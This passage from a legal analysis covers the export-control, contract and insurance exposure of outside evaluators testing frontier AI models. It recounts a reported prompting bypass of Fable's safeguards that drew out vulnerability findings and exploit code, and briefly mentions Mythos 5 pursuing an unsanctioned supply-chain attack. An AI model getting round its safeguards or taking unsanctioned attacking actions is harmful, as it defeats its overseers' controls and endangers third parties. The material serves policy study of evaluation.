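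The EU's 2021 Dual-Use Regulation works much the same way. An evaluator in Paris exports technology if she emails it to someone outside the EU or makes it available to them online, and since Brexit this includes colleagues in London. The nearest thing to a deemed export is a rule on technical assistance, which can cover help given to a resident of a non-EU country who is temporarily in the EU. The rule depends on residence, not citizenship. It applies only when the assistance relates to an item with a suspected weapons or military use, which would rarely be the case in an honest safety test.

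### Penalties and enforcement

A wilful violation of the ITAR can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison, according to PolicyRisk. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 sets the same maximum penalties for the EAR. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, so a tester who made an honest mistake about classification should not face prison.

The agencies can impose civil penalties without proving any such knowledge. The maximum for each violation is $300,000 under the EAR, before adjustment for inflation, and more than $1.2 million under the ITAR. Under both, the maximum is twice the value of the transaction if that is higher. If the South African tester read 20 controlled passages and BIS treated each as a separate violation, the EAR maximum would be $6 million.

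Civil liability is strict, so taking care is not a defence. The Institute notes that a developer would not automatically escape liability even if a user had tricked the model into answering. In a test without safeguards, the developer has an even weaker excuse, because it agreed to provide a model that answers. Care does affect the size of the penalty, since both agencies consider an organisation's compliance programme.

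Both agencies also reduce penalties for organisations that report their own violations. An evaluator that discovers a foreign colleague has read a controlled passage would normally stop access, work out who saw what, and send the agency a first notice followed by a full account. Reporting is usually voluntary, but the ITAR require immediate notice if technical data has gone to a prohibited country such as China or Iran. Because the ITAR count former citizenships, that duty could arise from sharing technical data in San Francisco with a Canadian who used to be a Chinese citizen. The evaluator's non-disclosure agreement should allow such a report, or the evaluator may have to choose between breaching its contract and concealing a violation.

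There is no public record of BIS or DDTC penalising a developer or an evaluator over an answer a model gave in a test. The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June 2026 concerned the models themselves. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a letter that required a licence before any export of Mythos or Fable to a foreign person. The lack of cases is limited reassurance for evaluators, because test logs are private and an agency would seldom learn of a violation unless someone reported it. Agencies often close self-reported cases with a warning or no action and don't publish the details, so an evaluator may already have reported a violation without the public knowing.

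## Export controls on the model itself

If the London non-profit's test had produced only scores on harmless questions, nobody would have been shown a controlled answer, but the developer would still have let foreign testers use a powerful model without safeguards. In June 2026 the Commerce Department treated the use of a model as an export for the first time, when it ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two of its models. The department withdrew the order after 18 days and no court ruled on it, so nobody knows whether it was lawful.

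### What a foreign tester receives

Most outside testers only send prompts. Some may also fine-tune the model remotely, and a tester could receive a copy of the weights.

Sending weights to London is an export in the ordinary sense because a file leaves the United States. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers weights the clearest fit for export controls because they are the technology itself.

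Giving a copy to the Canadian in San Francisco is a slightly harder case. The deemed export rule covers technology and source code, the instructions a programmer writes, but excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. BIS classed weights as technology when it put them on its control list in 2025, although they look more like object code because nobody can understand the model by reading them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also concludes that access to weights is probably a release of technology. A developer that lets a foreign researcher examine the weights remotely to study how the model works, without downloading them, has probably released whatever the researcher can learn from them.

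Remote fine-tuning is closer to prompting, because the new weights stay with the developer and are exported only if the developer then transfers them. In 2025 guidance consistent with this, BIS told cloud companies to be wary of training an advanced model for certain foreign-owned customers and transferring the resulting weights to them, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

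A tester who only prompts or fine-tunes the model therefore never receives it. Prompting or fine-tuning can be an export of the model only if using the model's abilities counts as receiving it.

### The rule on weights

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days, in January 2025. The rule mostly concerned chips, but it also added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List, which covered the weights of closed models (those with unpublished weights) trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The law firm Perkins Coie estimated that this threshold was roughly double the computation used to train the most advanced models of the time, so the entry covered no existing model.

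Exporting such weights to any country required a licence, except when the recipient was headquartered in the United States or one of 18 favoured places, including Britain and Canada, and stored the weights in a facility that met BIS's security standards. The London non-profit could have received a copy without a licence if its storage met those standards, but a licence application for a South African institute would have faced a presumption of denial. The control also did not cover deemed exports to permanent, regular employees of organisations from the favoured places. The South African tester could therefore have worked with the weights in San Francisco without a licence only if the non-profit employed her permanently, rather than for a fortnight.

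BIS did not control open-weight models. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) explains that nobody can practically contain weights after publication. The entry also excluded any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open model, so the threshold would have risen as open models improved.

The entry covered a closed model built from an open one only if the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the total, whichever was higher. If the total was 2 × 10^26 operations, the additional training had to exceed 5 × 10^25. An evaluator who fine-tunes an open model on a few thousand toxin questions uses a tiny fraction of that. Because the entry measured computing operations, a model had the same status with or without safeguards such as refusals.

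Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and BIS never enforced it. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rescission also removed entry 4E091.

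Closed weights no longer have their own entry on the Commerce Control List. The EAR still apply to them, but ordinarily as EAR99 items, so a developer can usually send them to Britain or South Africa without a licence. The developer still needs a licence for an embargoed country, for some weapons and military-intelligence uses, or if BIS has told it to get one.

Another entry could still cover the weights if they contained technology required for a listed item. That would be hard to argue for a general-purpose model, which isn't peculiarly responsible for producing any particular toxin. The argument is stronger for a model fine-tuned on unpublished methods of producing ricin, since its weights might contain those methods in a form that a prompt can retrieve.

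### Remote access to chips

The November rule also introduced controls on "remote access", which concern foreign companies that rent computing power. Under the new section 744.24, an exporter needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to supply a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the subject as access to advanced chips and servers ("super intelligence" is now the administration's official term for AI). A British tester who sends prompts to a model in California isn't renting chips in that sense.

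BIS controls even rented chips indirectly. It requires a licence for supplying the chips to the data centre, or for later putting them to the restricted use, rather than declaring remote use itself an export. It also warns data centres already serving such customers that they may face export restrictions if they continue without a licence. This fits the traditional view that BIS controls the movement of things and not the use of a service. But Morrison Foerster finds that BIS makes contestable assertions in the rule about the legal status of earlier remote-access arrangements, so the agency may be starting to read its powers more broadly.

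### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for using the model to defend software.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way to prompt Fable that bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. According to Reddie, the information reached officials through Amazon's chief executive.

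On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an is-informed letter. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses these letters to tell an individual company that it now needs a licence for a specific item or transaction. They take effect immediately, without public consultation, and are normally confidential. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, BIS had used them fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and those letters named particular customers.

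This control required a licence before any export of Fable or Mythos to a foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationalities in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

Officials blamed the export control on Anthropic's response to the bypass. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated the bypass, which he described as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the administration reluctantly imposed the export control as a last resort. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who told Axios that the administration had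 tried and failed to get the release paused. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official who complained of the company's "recklessness".

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a very different account, saying that the company had received only verbal evidence of a bypass that essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. The vulnerabilities it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without any bypass. Before launch, the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations had helped test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, and nobody had found a method that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic accepted that the government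 should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. It argued that recalling a model over one narrow bypass would halt nearly all new releases if applied as a general standard.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) reports that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, a detail the company's first statement left out. By then, Anthropic had given the same task to eight other models, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration.

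Anthropic has the better evidence on how dangerous the bypass was. It named the models that could do the same thing, and the government has published nothing comparable. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, considered both the original and the improved safeguards extraordinarily strong. But Anthropic has not answered, in either of its statements, Sacks's charge that it refused to act when officials asked. It did later train a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often.

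The order also made people suspicious because it targeted Anthropic. The Pentagon had already designated the company a supply chain risk, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities. Some commentators abroad saw the order as an attack on foreigners' access to American AI. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, thinks it more likely that officials wanted to stop a model they considered unsafe and that export control was the only tool immediately available. That would explain well why officials responded with a ban on foreigners when they were worried about a bypass that Americans could exploit just as easily.

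On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Fable remained subject to export controls. Four days later Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, writing that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, as Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes him. Access returned on 1 July. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power to help test them.

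### What happened to foreign evaluators

UK AISI had tested Fable's safeguards shortly before the launch, and the order contained no exception for allied governments. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban extended to cyber defenders from international partners. The 26 June approval did not help those defenders, because Anthropic describes its beneficiaries as US organisations. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to extend Mythos access to international partners. It isn't publicly known whether any foreign evaluator applied for a licence in the meantime.

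An order like this works against its own purpose. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* finds that outside evaluators need more access to help developers find bypasses as models become more sophisticated. The June order removed foreign evaluators just when a bypass had come to light. Rozenshtein similarly argues that Anthropic might have needed some of its foreign staff to fix the problem.

Foreign evaluators got access again. UK AISI published a post in October 2026 on why Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned attack on a software supply chain, so it had clearly been working with the model. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks.

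Anthropic released its next model, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September without first giving it to UK AISI, according to a Financial Times report described in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Comparable American organisations did get it beforehand. The newspaper said this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, and reported that British officials feared a wider protectionist turn among American companies.

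Export law probably did not require this. Commerce had lifted its order two months earlier, and at about the same time UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Anthropic has not explained its decision. It might well have become more cautious after losing its best product for 18 days over foreign access, but there is no direct evidence that this was the reason, and withholding one model doesn't establish a policy.

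### Whether using a model is an export

In the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, Commerce cited two provisions as its authority. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50, part of the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.

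The military-intelligence provision is a poor basis for a ban that included Britons and Canadians. Mayer Brown, another law firm, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement on that ground. The provision on emerging technology isn't tied to a list of countries, so it was the better basis. But both provisions concern exports and transfers of an item, so Commerce had to show that the model was an item and that using it over the internet was an export of it.

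Commerce had never treated a whole AI model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Technology must also be necessary for some item, and Mayer Brown points out that Commerce did not identify such an item for Fable or Mythos.

The other step, showing that remote use of a model is an export, is even harder for the government. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the view that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions are still on its website, and the industry relies on them. BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. Harvard Law Review applies this reasoning to Fable, whose users send prompts and receive replies but never see its weights, architecture or source code.

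The government's best counterargument is that access allows distillation. Someone who sends a model an enormous number of questions can train another model on the answers and so reproduce part of what the original can do. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this to its models. The Commerce Department could therefore argue that giving someone access to a model slowly transfers the technology.

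Harvard Law Review replies by comparing the model to object code. A skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, but the EAR don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. If the possibility of extraction doesn't trigger the deemed export rule for object code, it is hard to see why it should for a model.

This reply is stronger for the Canadian in San Francisco than for his colleague in London, because sending object code abroad is still an export. For the colleague in London, a developer has to rely mainly on BIS's cloud-computing opinions. Those are only advice, and BIS could change its position, though a company that had followed them could fairly complain that it had no warning.

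Distillation is a weak reason to ban all outside testers. It requires bulk querying, which a developer can detect and limit. A tester who sends a few thousand prompts under contract is unlikely to obtain a usable copy of the model.

Rozenshtein suggests that the government could treat dangerous answers as controlled technology, which avoids the problem because the user plainly receives an answer. But Commerce's letter named the models, not any class of answers. Harvard Law Review finds it plausible that Anthropic could rely on the EAR's exclusion for widely distributed software. That seems doubtful even for Fable, since the public could use it but nobody could obtain a copy. The exclusion would not protect an unmitigated model that only a few testers had used.

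The government might have done better with sanctions law, under which the Treasury already restricts some cloud-based services to Russia. But the sanctions statute bars controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers, and it doesn't expand BIS's authority under the EAR.

Under the existing rules, the critics probably have the better argument that sending prompts to a model is not an export of the model. But a company that receives a letter still has to either comply at once, as Anthropic did while disagreeing, or risk penalties while it waits for a court to rule.

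### The lawsuit and the bills in Congress

Legion LegalTech, a litigation technology company, sued the United States in a Washington federal court on 23 June. It had built its platform on Fable and had employees in Canada. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable and argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and that Fable and its answers were informational materials.

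The case ended without a ruling because Legion dropped it after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Shutzer was one of Legion's lawyers. Another challenger would also struggle to get a ruling if Commerce again withdrew an order within weeks. Congress has also exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the usual law on judicial review of agencies, so a challenger generally has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, not just that they made a poor decision.

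Congress could settle the question with the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the export control statute to let BIS regulate remote access to items under the EAR. The House passed the bill in January 2026, and it was still pending on 30 June. BIS presented its November rule on chips as an extension of existing controls, not as the use of any new power over remote access.

Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein treat the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. Courts tend to give such evidence little weight, since members of Congress may vote for a bill just to remove doubt. The long-standing opinions are better evidence. If the bill became law, BIS would still have to decide which remote access needed a licence, so a foreign tester would not automatically need one.

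Two members of the House introduced a separate, narrower bill, the Cloud Security Act, on 26 June. According to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026), it would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse of advanced chips to the Commerce Department. The bill would have little effect on evaluators.

### Unmitigated models in foreign hands

Officials acted in June because a prompt could reportedly bypass Fable's safeguards. A developer that gives testers an unmitigated version removes the same safeguards on purpose, so any danger from the model's abilities is greater. But the public could use Fable, whereas an evaluator's team is small, under contract and known to the developer by name.

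The second letter suggests that officials cared a lot about who had access. Commerce freed Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, four days before it freed Fable, and let the trusted partners' foreign employees use Mythos. A developer could cite this in asking for the same treatment for vetted testers. The precedent is weak because the partners were American organisations on a government-approved list, while the London non-profit is neither American nor on a list.

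Mayer Brown describes two possible readings of the June letter. On the broad reading, any foreign person's remote use of a model might need a licence. The narrow reading is that BIS was concerned only with the hacking abilities of these particular models. The narrow reading fits the events better, since BIS has not extended the requirement to the industry. Even so, tests of models without safeguards could still need a licence under it, particularly tests of hacking.

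| What the foreign tester receives | Position under the general rules | If BIS sends the developer a letter like June's |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the weights | An export or probable deemed export, but usually no licence needed for Britain, Canada or South Africa | Licence needed |
| Remote fine-tuning | Probably not an export of the model | Licence needed, unless a court rejects BIS's view of access |
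| Prompts only | Probably not an export of the model | Licence needed, unless a court rejects BIS's view of access |

The general rules on controlled answers apply in every row, whatever the status of the model.

A letter like June's would cut off the London non-profit's British, Canadian and South African testers the same day, effectively ending its planned two-week test. The American in San Francisco isn't a foreign person, but her employer is, so the developer would probably have to close the non-profit's account and make a separate arrangement with her.

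Developers can limit the disruption export controls cause by recording each tester's citizenship and immigration status before the test. Anthropic had to shut out Americans because it could not tell them apart from its other users. A developer with a dozen named testers can close only the accounts it has to, so the American members of a team with mixed citizenship could finish their part.

A developer can withdraw API access in minutes, but it cannot recall a copy of the weights from a computer in London. The June requirement also covered reexports and transfers within a foreign country, so passing a copy from one London organisation to another could have required a licence. The letter was addressed to Anthropic, and it is unclear how far it would have bound an evaluator that already held a copy. But an evaluator that knew about the letter and helped the developer evade it could be liable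 for aiding a violation.

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a control under 0Y521, a temporary category for items that have no entry on the control list yet, and specify the technical features that cause concern. Developers and evaluators would then know before a test began whether the model needed a licence, and could apply for one or ask BIS to exempt the work.

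## Indemnities and insurance

The London non-profit and the developer can agree by contract which of them pays if a test leads to a lawsuit, though not whether BIS requires a licence. For example, the contract can include an indemnity, in which one party promises to pay the other's losses or legal costs. Either party can also buy insurance.

### What a testing contract contains

Few contracts for testing frontier models are public. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examined twelve evaluation projects but judged the evaluators' access and independence from outward signs, because the contract terms were undisclosed. No indemnity for testing a model without safeguards appears to be public, whether given by the developer or by the tester.

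A contract for the London test would probably cover at least these points:

- Permitted use. The team may ask about toxins to score the model, but may not use the account for its own research.
- Confidentiality. The contract names who may see the log and what the team must do if a court demands it.
- Security duties, such as encryption, individual accounts, a date for deleting the log and a deadline for reporting a leak.
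- A cap on liability, which limits what one party can owe the other.
- An indemnity, if the parties agree on one.

Commercial contracts often exclude breaches of confidentiality from the cap on liability. For a tester, that exception can defeat the purpose of the cap, because a leaked transcript is both a breach of confidentiality and the most likely cause of a large loss.

Developers' ordinary terms suggest where negotiations start. OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024 required any business using its services to indemnify OpenAI against other people's claims arising from that use. They capped OpenAI's own liability at $100 or what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months, whichever was greater. A non-profit with free access that accepted those terms unchanged could have recovered at most $100 from OpenAI.

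A testing contract would normally replace such terms, but the developer has more bargaining power. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that outside evaluations typically happen because a company opts in or pays for them, so the company controls the terms.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent testing organisations, has tried to set a minimum standard with AEF-1 (2025), which requires "sufficient technical access" to assess whatever the evaluator is testing (quoted in Charnock et al.). SecureBio, which helped to write AEF-1, applies it by refusing funding that depends on results and keeping control of its methods and conclusions. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information from a public report, but not unfavourable findings.

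Those rules protect the evaluator's findings but not its finances. An evaluator could apparently follow every practice SecureBio describes and still have promised to cover a developer's losses without limit.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) discusses evaluators who work inside a developer's offices with access like an employee's. It recommends agreeing in advance on access, security, independence and legal protections. The main legal protection it proposes is a promise by the developer not to sue testers who stay within the agreed scope, which would not protect a tester from a lawsuit by a poisoning victim.

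Their security terms might reduce the non-profit's exposure more. If testers work on the developer's own devices and cannot take copies away, a thief who breaks into the London office will not find the log.

### What an indemnity cannot do

An indemnity doesn't stop a poisoning victim from suing the non-profit, the developer or both, and it is worth only what the party that gave it can pay.

The wording also affects when the developer has to pay. Under California's Civil Code, if the developer promises to cover the non-profit's *liability*, the non-profit can demand payment once it becomes liable to the victim. If the promise covers only *damages*, the non-profit generally has to pay the victim before it can claim the money back, which could make the promise useless to an organisation that can't afford to pay first.

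Courts often refuse to enforce indemnities for crimes and deliberate wrongs. California law voids a promise to indemnify someone for a future act if that person knows the act is unlawful when committing it. A scientist who sold the toxin answer to an attacker could not rely on the developer's indemnity to cover the resulting liability.

A promise to reimburse a fine for an accidental export violation may well be valid, but it doesn't authorise the export, and BIS could still bar the non-profit from receiving American exports. A more useful clause would require the non-profit to disclose its testers' citizenships and the developer to obtain any licence needed, since those duties could prevent the violation.

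### If the non-profit promises to pay

Suppose a non-profit has a budget of $5 million, no other assets and no insurance that applies. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) It promises to indemnify the developer against any loss from the test. A thief then uses a stolen answer in an attack, and a court orders the developer to pay the victims $500 million. The non-profit can pay at most $5 million, or 1% of the loss, and then has to close, so the developer must pay the other $495 million.

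The promise also does little to make the non-profit careful. Suppose a secure document system costs $200,000 and cuts the chance of such a leak from 1% to 0.5%. On average, it prevents $2.5 million of harm (0.5% of $500 million), far more than it costs. But the non-profit cannot lose more than its $5 million, so the system saves it only $25,000 on average, and it has no financial reason to buy the system.

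Giving an unlimited indemnity could lead a small evaluator to drop the questions closest to weapons, which costs nothing, instead of paying to secure the log. This would make the test less informative without making the log more secure.

### If the developer promises to pay

If the developer instead promised to cover the non-profit's liability, it would bear the whole $500 million even if it had taken reasonable care and would otherwise have owed the victims nothing. The $200,000 system would then save the developer $2.5 million on average, so the developer would have good reason to buy it for the non-profit and check that the testers use it. The victims would also be better off, because a company able to pay the judgment would be covering it.

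Even with the document system in place, the promise costs the developer $2.5 million per test on average, half the non-profit's annual budget, so the developer would probably insist on a limit. A promise limited to $50 million would still cover lawyers and most claims by a single victim, but it would not save the non-profit after the $500 million attack.

Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic disclosed uncapped indemnities in its prospectus, but there is no public sign that any of them protects outside testers. Anthropic also disclosed a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance did not fully cover, which suggests that a leading developer could survive a $500 million loss.

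A developer that carries the risk will also want more control over the test. It might ask to approve prompts in advance or forbid the most hazardous ones. The contract would have to preserve the evaluator's control over its methods, or the developer could use the indemnity to weaken the test.

Control of the lawsuit can cause a similar problem. Whoever pays for a defence usually expects to run it, and the developer's lawyers might prefer to blame the London team for the leak. The non-profit should therefore insist on its own lawyer, paid for by the developer.

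### Whether indemnities make testers careless

People may take less care when somebody else will pay for their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. In the example, the developer's promise cuts the document system's financial value to the non-profit from $25,000 to zero. This only slightly weakens the non-profit's incentive to buy the system, because $25,000 was already far too little to justify the purchase.

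Contracts usually deal with moral hazard in three ways, one of which is a deductible that makes the non-profit pay the first part of any loss. With a $100,000 deductible, the document system in the example would save the non-profit only $500 on average, so the deductible gives it little incentive to prevent rare disasters. The incentive is stronger for frequent, less expensive accidents, such as a lost laptop that costs $80,000 to investigate.

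An exclusion for recklessness removes the indemnity if the team ignores an obvious danger. This puts the non-profit's whole $5 million at risk again, but only for the worst conduct. It also gives the developer an argument for refusing to pay after any serious leak. To limit that risk, the contract could require the developer to pay for the non-profit's defence until a court finds that the non-profit was reckless.

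Security conditions are the best of the three for a small evaluator. The developer can require the document system, pay for it, and inspect it before switching off the model's filters. The conditions should be specific enough to check, such as encrypting the log and recording who opens each file, so the two sides don't later argue about what "reasonable security" meant.

Testers also have reasons besides money to be careful. They work in this field because they want to prevent attacks, and a leak could end their careers no matter who paid the damages.

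### What insurance pays for

The non-profit could try to insure the risk instead, but ordinary policies leave large gaps:

| Policy | What it usually covers | If a thief uses the log to poison someone |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Injury and property damage | May pay, unless an exclusion applies |
| Professional liability | Clients' losses from mistakes in a service | Often excludes bodily injury |
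| Cyber | Investigating and responding to a data breach | Pays for the breach, but seldom for the poisoning |

Until recently, most insurance policies did not mention AI. According to the law firm Fenwick, insurers covered it implicitly, for example when a cyber policy covered a data breach involving an AI system. Insurers now prefer to mention AI explicitly, more often to exclude it than to cover it.

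Much of the new wording comes from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the analytics company Verisk, whose standard forms many insurers use. In January 2026 it introduced three exclusions for generative AI:

- CG 40 47 is the broadest. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes it as an optional addition to general liability policies that removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation).
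- CG 40 48 removes only the cover for "personal and advertising injury", so a policy with this form could still pay for a poisoning.
- CG 35 08 applies to separate policies for products and completed work. According to Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), it removes cover for injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI. It matters more to a developer selling a model than to a non-profit testing one.

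If the non-profit's policy contained the CG 40 47 exclusion, its insurer would argue that the poisoning arose out of generative AI because a model wrote the recipe. The non-profit could reply that the injury arose from a burglary, as it might have if the thief had stolen a chemist's notebook. American courts often read "arising out of" broadly, which helps the insurer, but they also tend to resolve doubts about an exclusion in the policyholder's favour. The insurer probably has the better argument here, because the model's answer made the stolen log dangerous.

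The forms are optional, so some policies will not contain them. But *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* (Insurance News) reports that commercial insurers have moved from "discussing to implementing" AI exclusions, and *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported in July that insurers appeared to be preparing to exclude AI risk. An evaluator should check its policy at every renewal, because the new policy may exclude AI risks that the old one covered.

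Older exclusions for CBRN risks can apply even if a policy does not mention AI. American liability policies routinely exclude most nuclear accidents. In the London market, a standard clause from 2003 excludes losses caused by chemical and biological weapons. If the non-profit's policy included that clause, it would not cover a ricin attack, whether or not a model supplied the recipe.

Large developers have trouble with insurance too. Anthropic warned investors that its insurance might not be sufficient for a catastrophic AI incident and that there might be no single insurer able to cover one (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus, so the warning is not a forecast, but it does mean that the developer would have to back a large indemnity more with its own money than with insurance.

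*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) discusses a mutual (an insurer owned by its policyholders), which could borrow engineers from AI companies to judge risks that ordinary insurers don't understand. It also suggests channelling liability, which means making one party exclusively liable by law. Channelling would protect the non-profit better than an indemnity, because the victim could sue only the developer. But channelling would require a new law, and a careless tester would owe the victim nothing.

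### Government-backed schemes

Governments sometimes cover losses that private insurers will not. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) argues for policy measures to build an AI insurance market in the United States. Three existing American schemes share large losses in other ways.

**Public Law 85-804**, passed in 1958, lets certain agencies, when it would help national defence, make contracts on terms that other laws would not allow. They use it to indemnify contractors against risks that a contract defines as "unusually hazardous or nuclear". A senior official has to approve the indemnity. The government then pays claims for death, injury and property damage that the contractor's insurance doesn't cover, except for the deductible, which the contractor pays. In 1998 the Army used the law to protect the maker of its anthrax vaccine,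 which could not get adequate insurance.

This law could cover some model testing today. The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, can use it. If CAISI hired the non-profit to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the department could define a leak of the answers as an unusually hazardous risk and indemnify the team. Officials would have to accept that the work served national defence, which seems plausible for such a test. The law could not cover a test that a developer arranged privately, because the government would not be a party to the contract. It is unclear whether an unpaid research agreement would qualify.

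**The Price-Anderson Act** covers nuclear reactors. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes three layers of cover. Private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, and the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, with each operator contributing afterward. The government is responsible for the third layer, but for commercial reactors the Act caps liability at the first two and commits Congress only to decide what further compensation to provide. The cover includes anyone else who may be liable, such as a reactor's designer, so suppliers don't each have to insure against a meltdown.

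If Congress created a similar scheme for AI, an evaluator would be in much the same position as a supplier. Developers would pay for insurance that also covered the outsiders who test their models. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes a comparable structure for AI catastrophes, in which the government could also give insurers summary scores from its classified tests to help them set prices.

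The second layer would be hard to copy. The United States has more than 90 reactors, so $13 billion comes to less than $150 million per reactor. If five AI developers shared the same sum, each would owe $2.6 billion. Congress would also have to pass a new law, because Price-Anderson covers only nuclear incidents.

**The SAFETY Act** of 2002 limits lawsuits over anti-terrorism technology. A company applies to the Department of Homeland Security, which examines whether the technology works and sets the amount of insurance the company must carry. If the department approves the technology and terrorists then attack, the company's liability cannot exceed that insurance, and victims cannot obtain punitive damages. The department can also certify the technology, which gives the company a defence against the whole claim unless it misled officials through fraud or wilful misconduct. The Act does not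 pay damages, so it leaves some losses with the victims, whereas a Public Law 85-804 indemnity helps to pay them.

The Act covers services and software as well as equipment, and the department can give temporary protection to technology still being tested. An evaluator could plausibly apply today by describing its biosecurity tests as a service designed to prevent terrorism. A developer would find it harder to get approval for a general-purpose model, because the Act covers technology designed or adapted for a specific anti-terrorism purpose.

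Even an approved evaluator could not be sure that the Act would protect it if someone used its leaked records in an attack. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to find that the attack was an act of terrorism under the Act, which a private poisoning probably would not be. The evaluator would also have to show that it had deployed its service in defence against that attack, even though the attacker got the recipe from its log. Courts have given little guidance. After a gunman attacked a Las Vegas concert in 2017, MGM Resorts argued that the Act protected it because it had used an approved security contractor, but it settled with the victims for up to $800 million before any court ruled on that argument.

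## Safe harbors and exemptions in law

A safe harbor blocks a claim, or makes it harder to win, if the tester met certain conditions, whereas an indemnity pays for a claim after somebody has brought it. A safe harbor can therefore cover prosecutions and export penalties, which no contract between the developer and the London non-profit can prevent.

How well a safe harbor protects testers depends on who qualifies, what conduct it covers, whose claims it blocks, what conditions it sets and who decides whether the tester met them. Protection for "employees", for example, would leave out a toxin specialist whom the non-profit hires for two weeks. Protection for "testing" might not cover showing the model's answers to the developer's engineers afterwards. If the developer judges whether the team acted in good faith, the protection is least reliable just after the team has published findings that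 embarrass the developer.

The identity of the person granting the protection matters most, because nobody can give up somebody else's claim.

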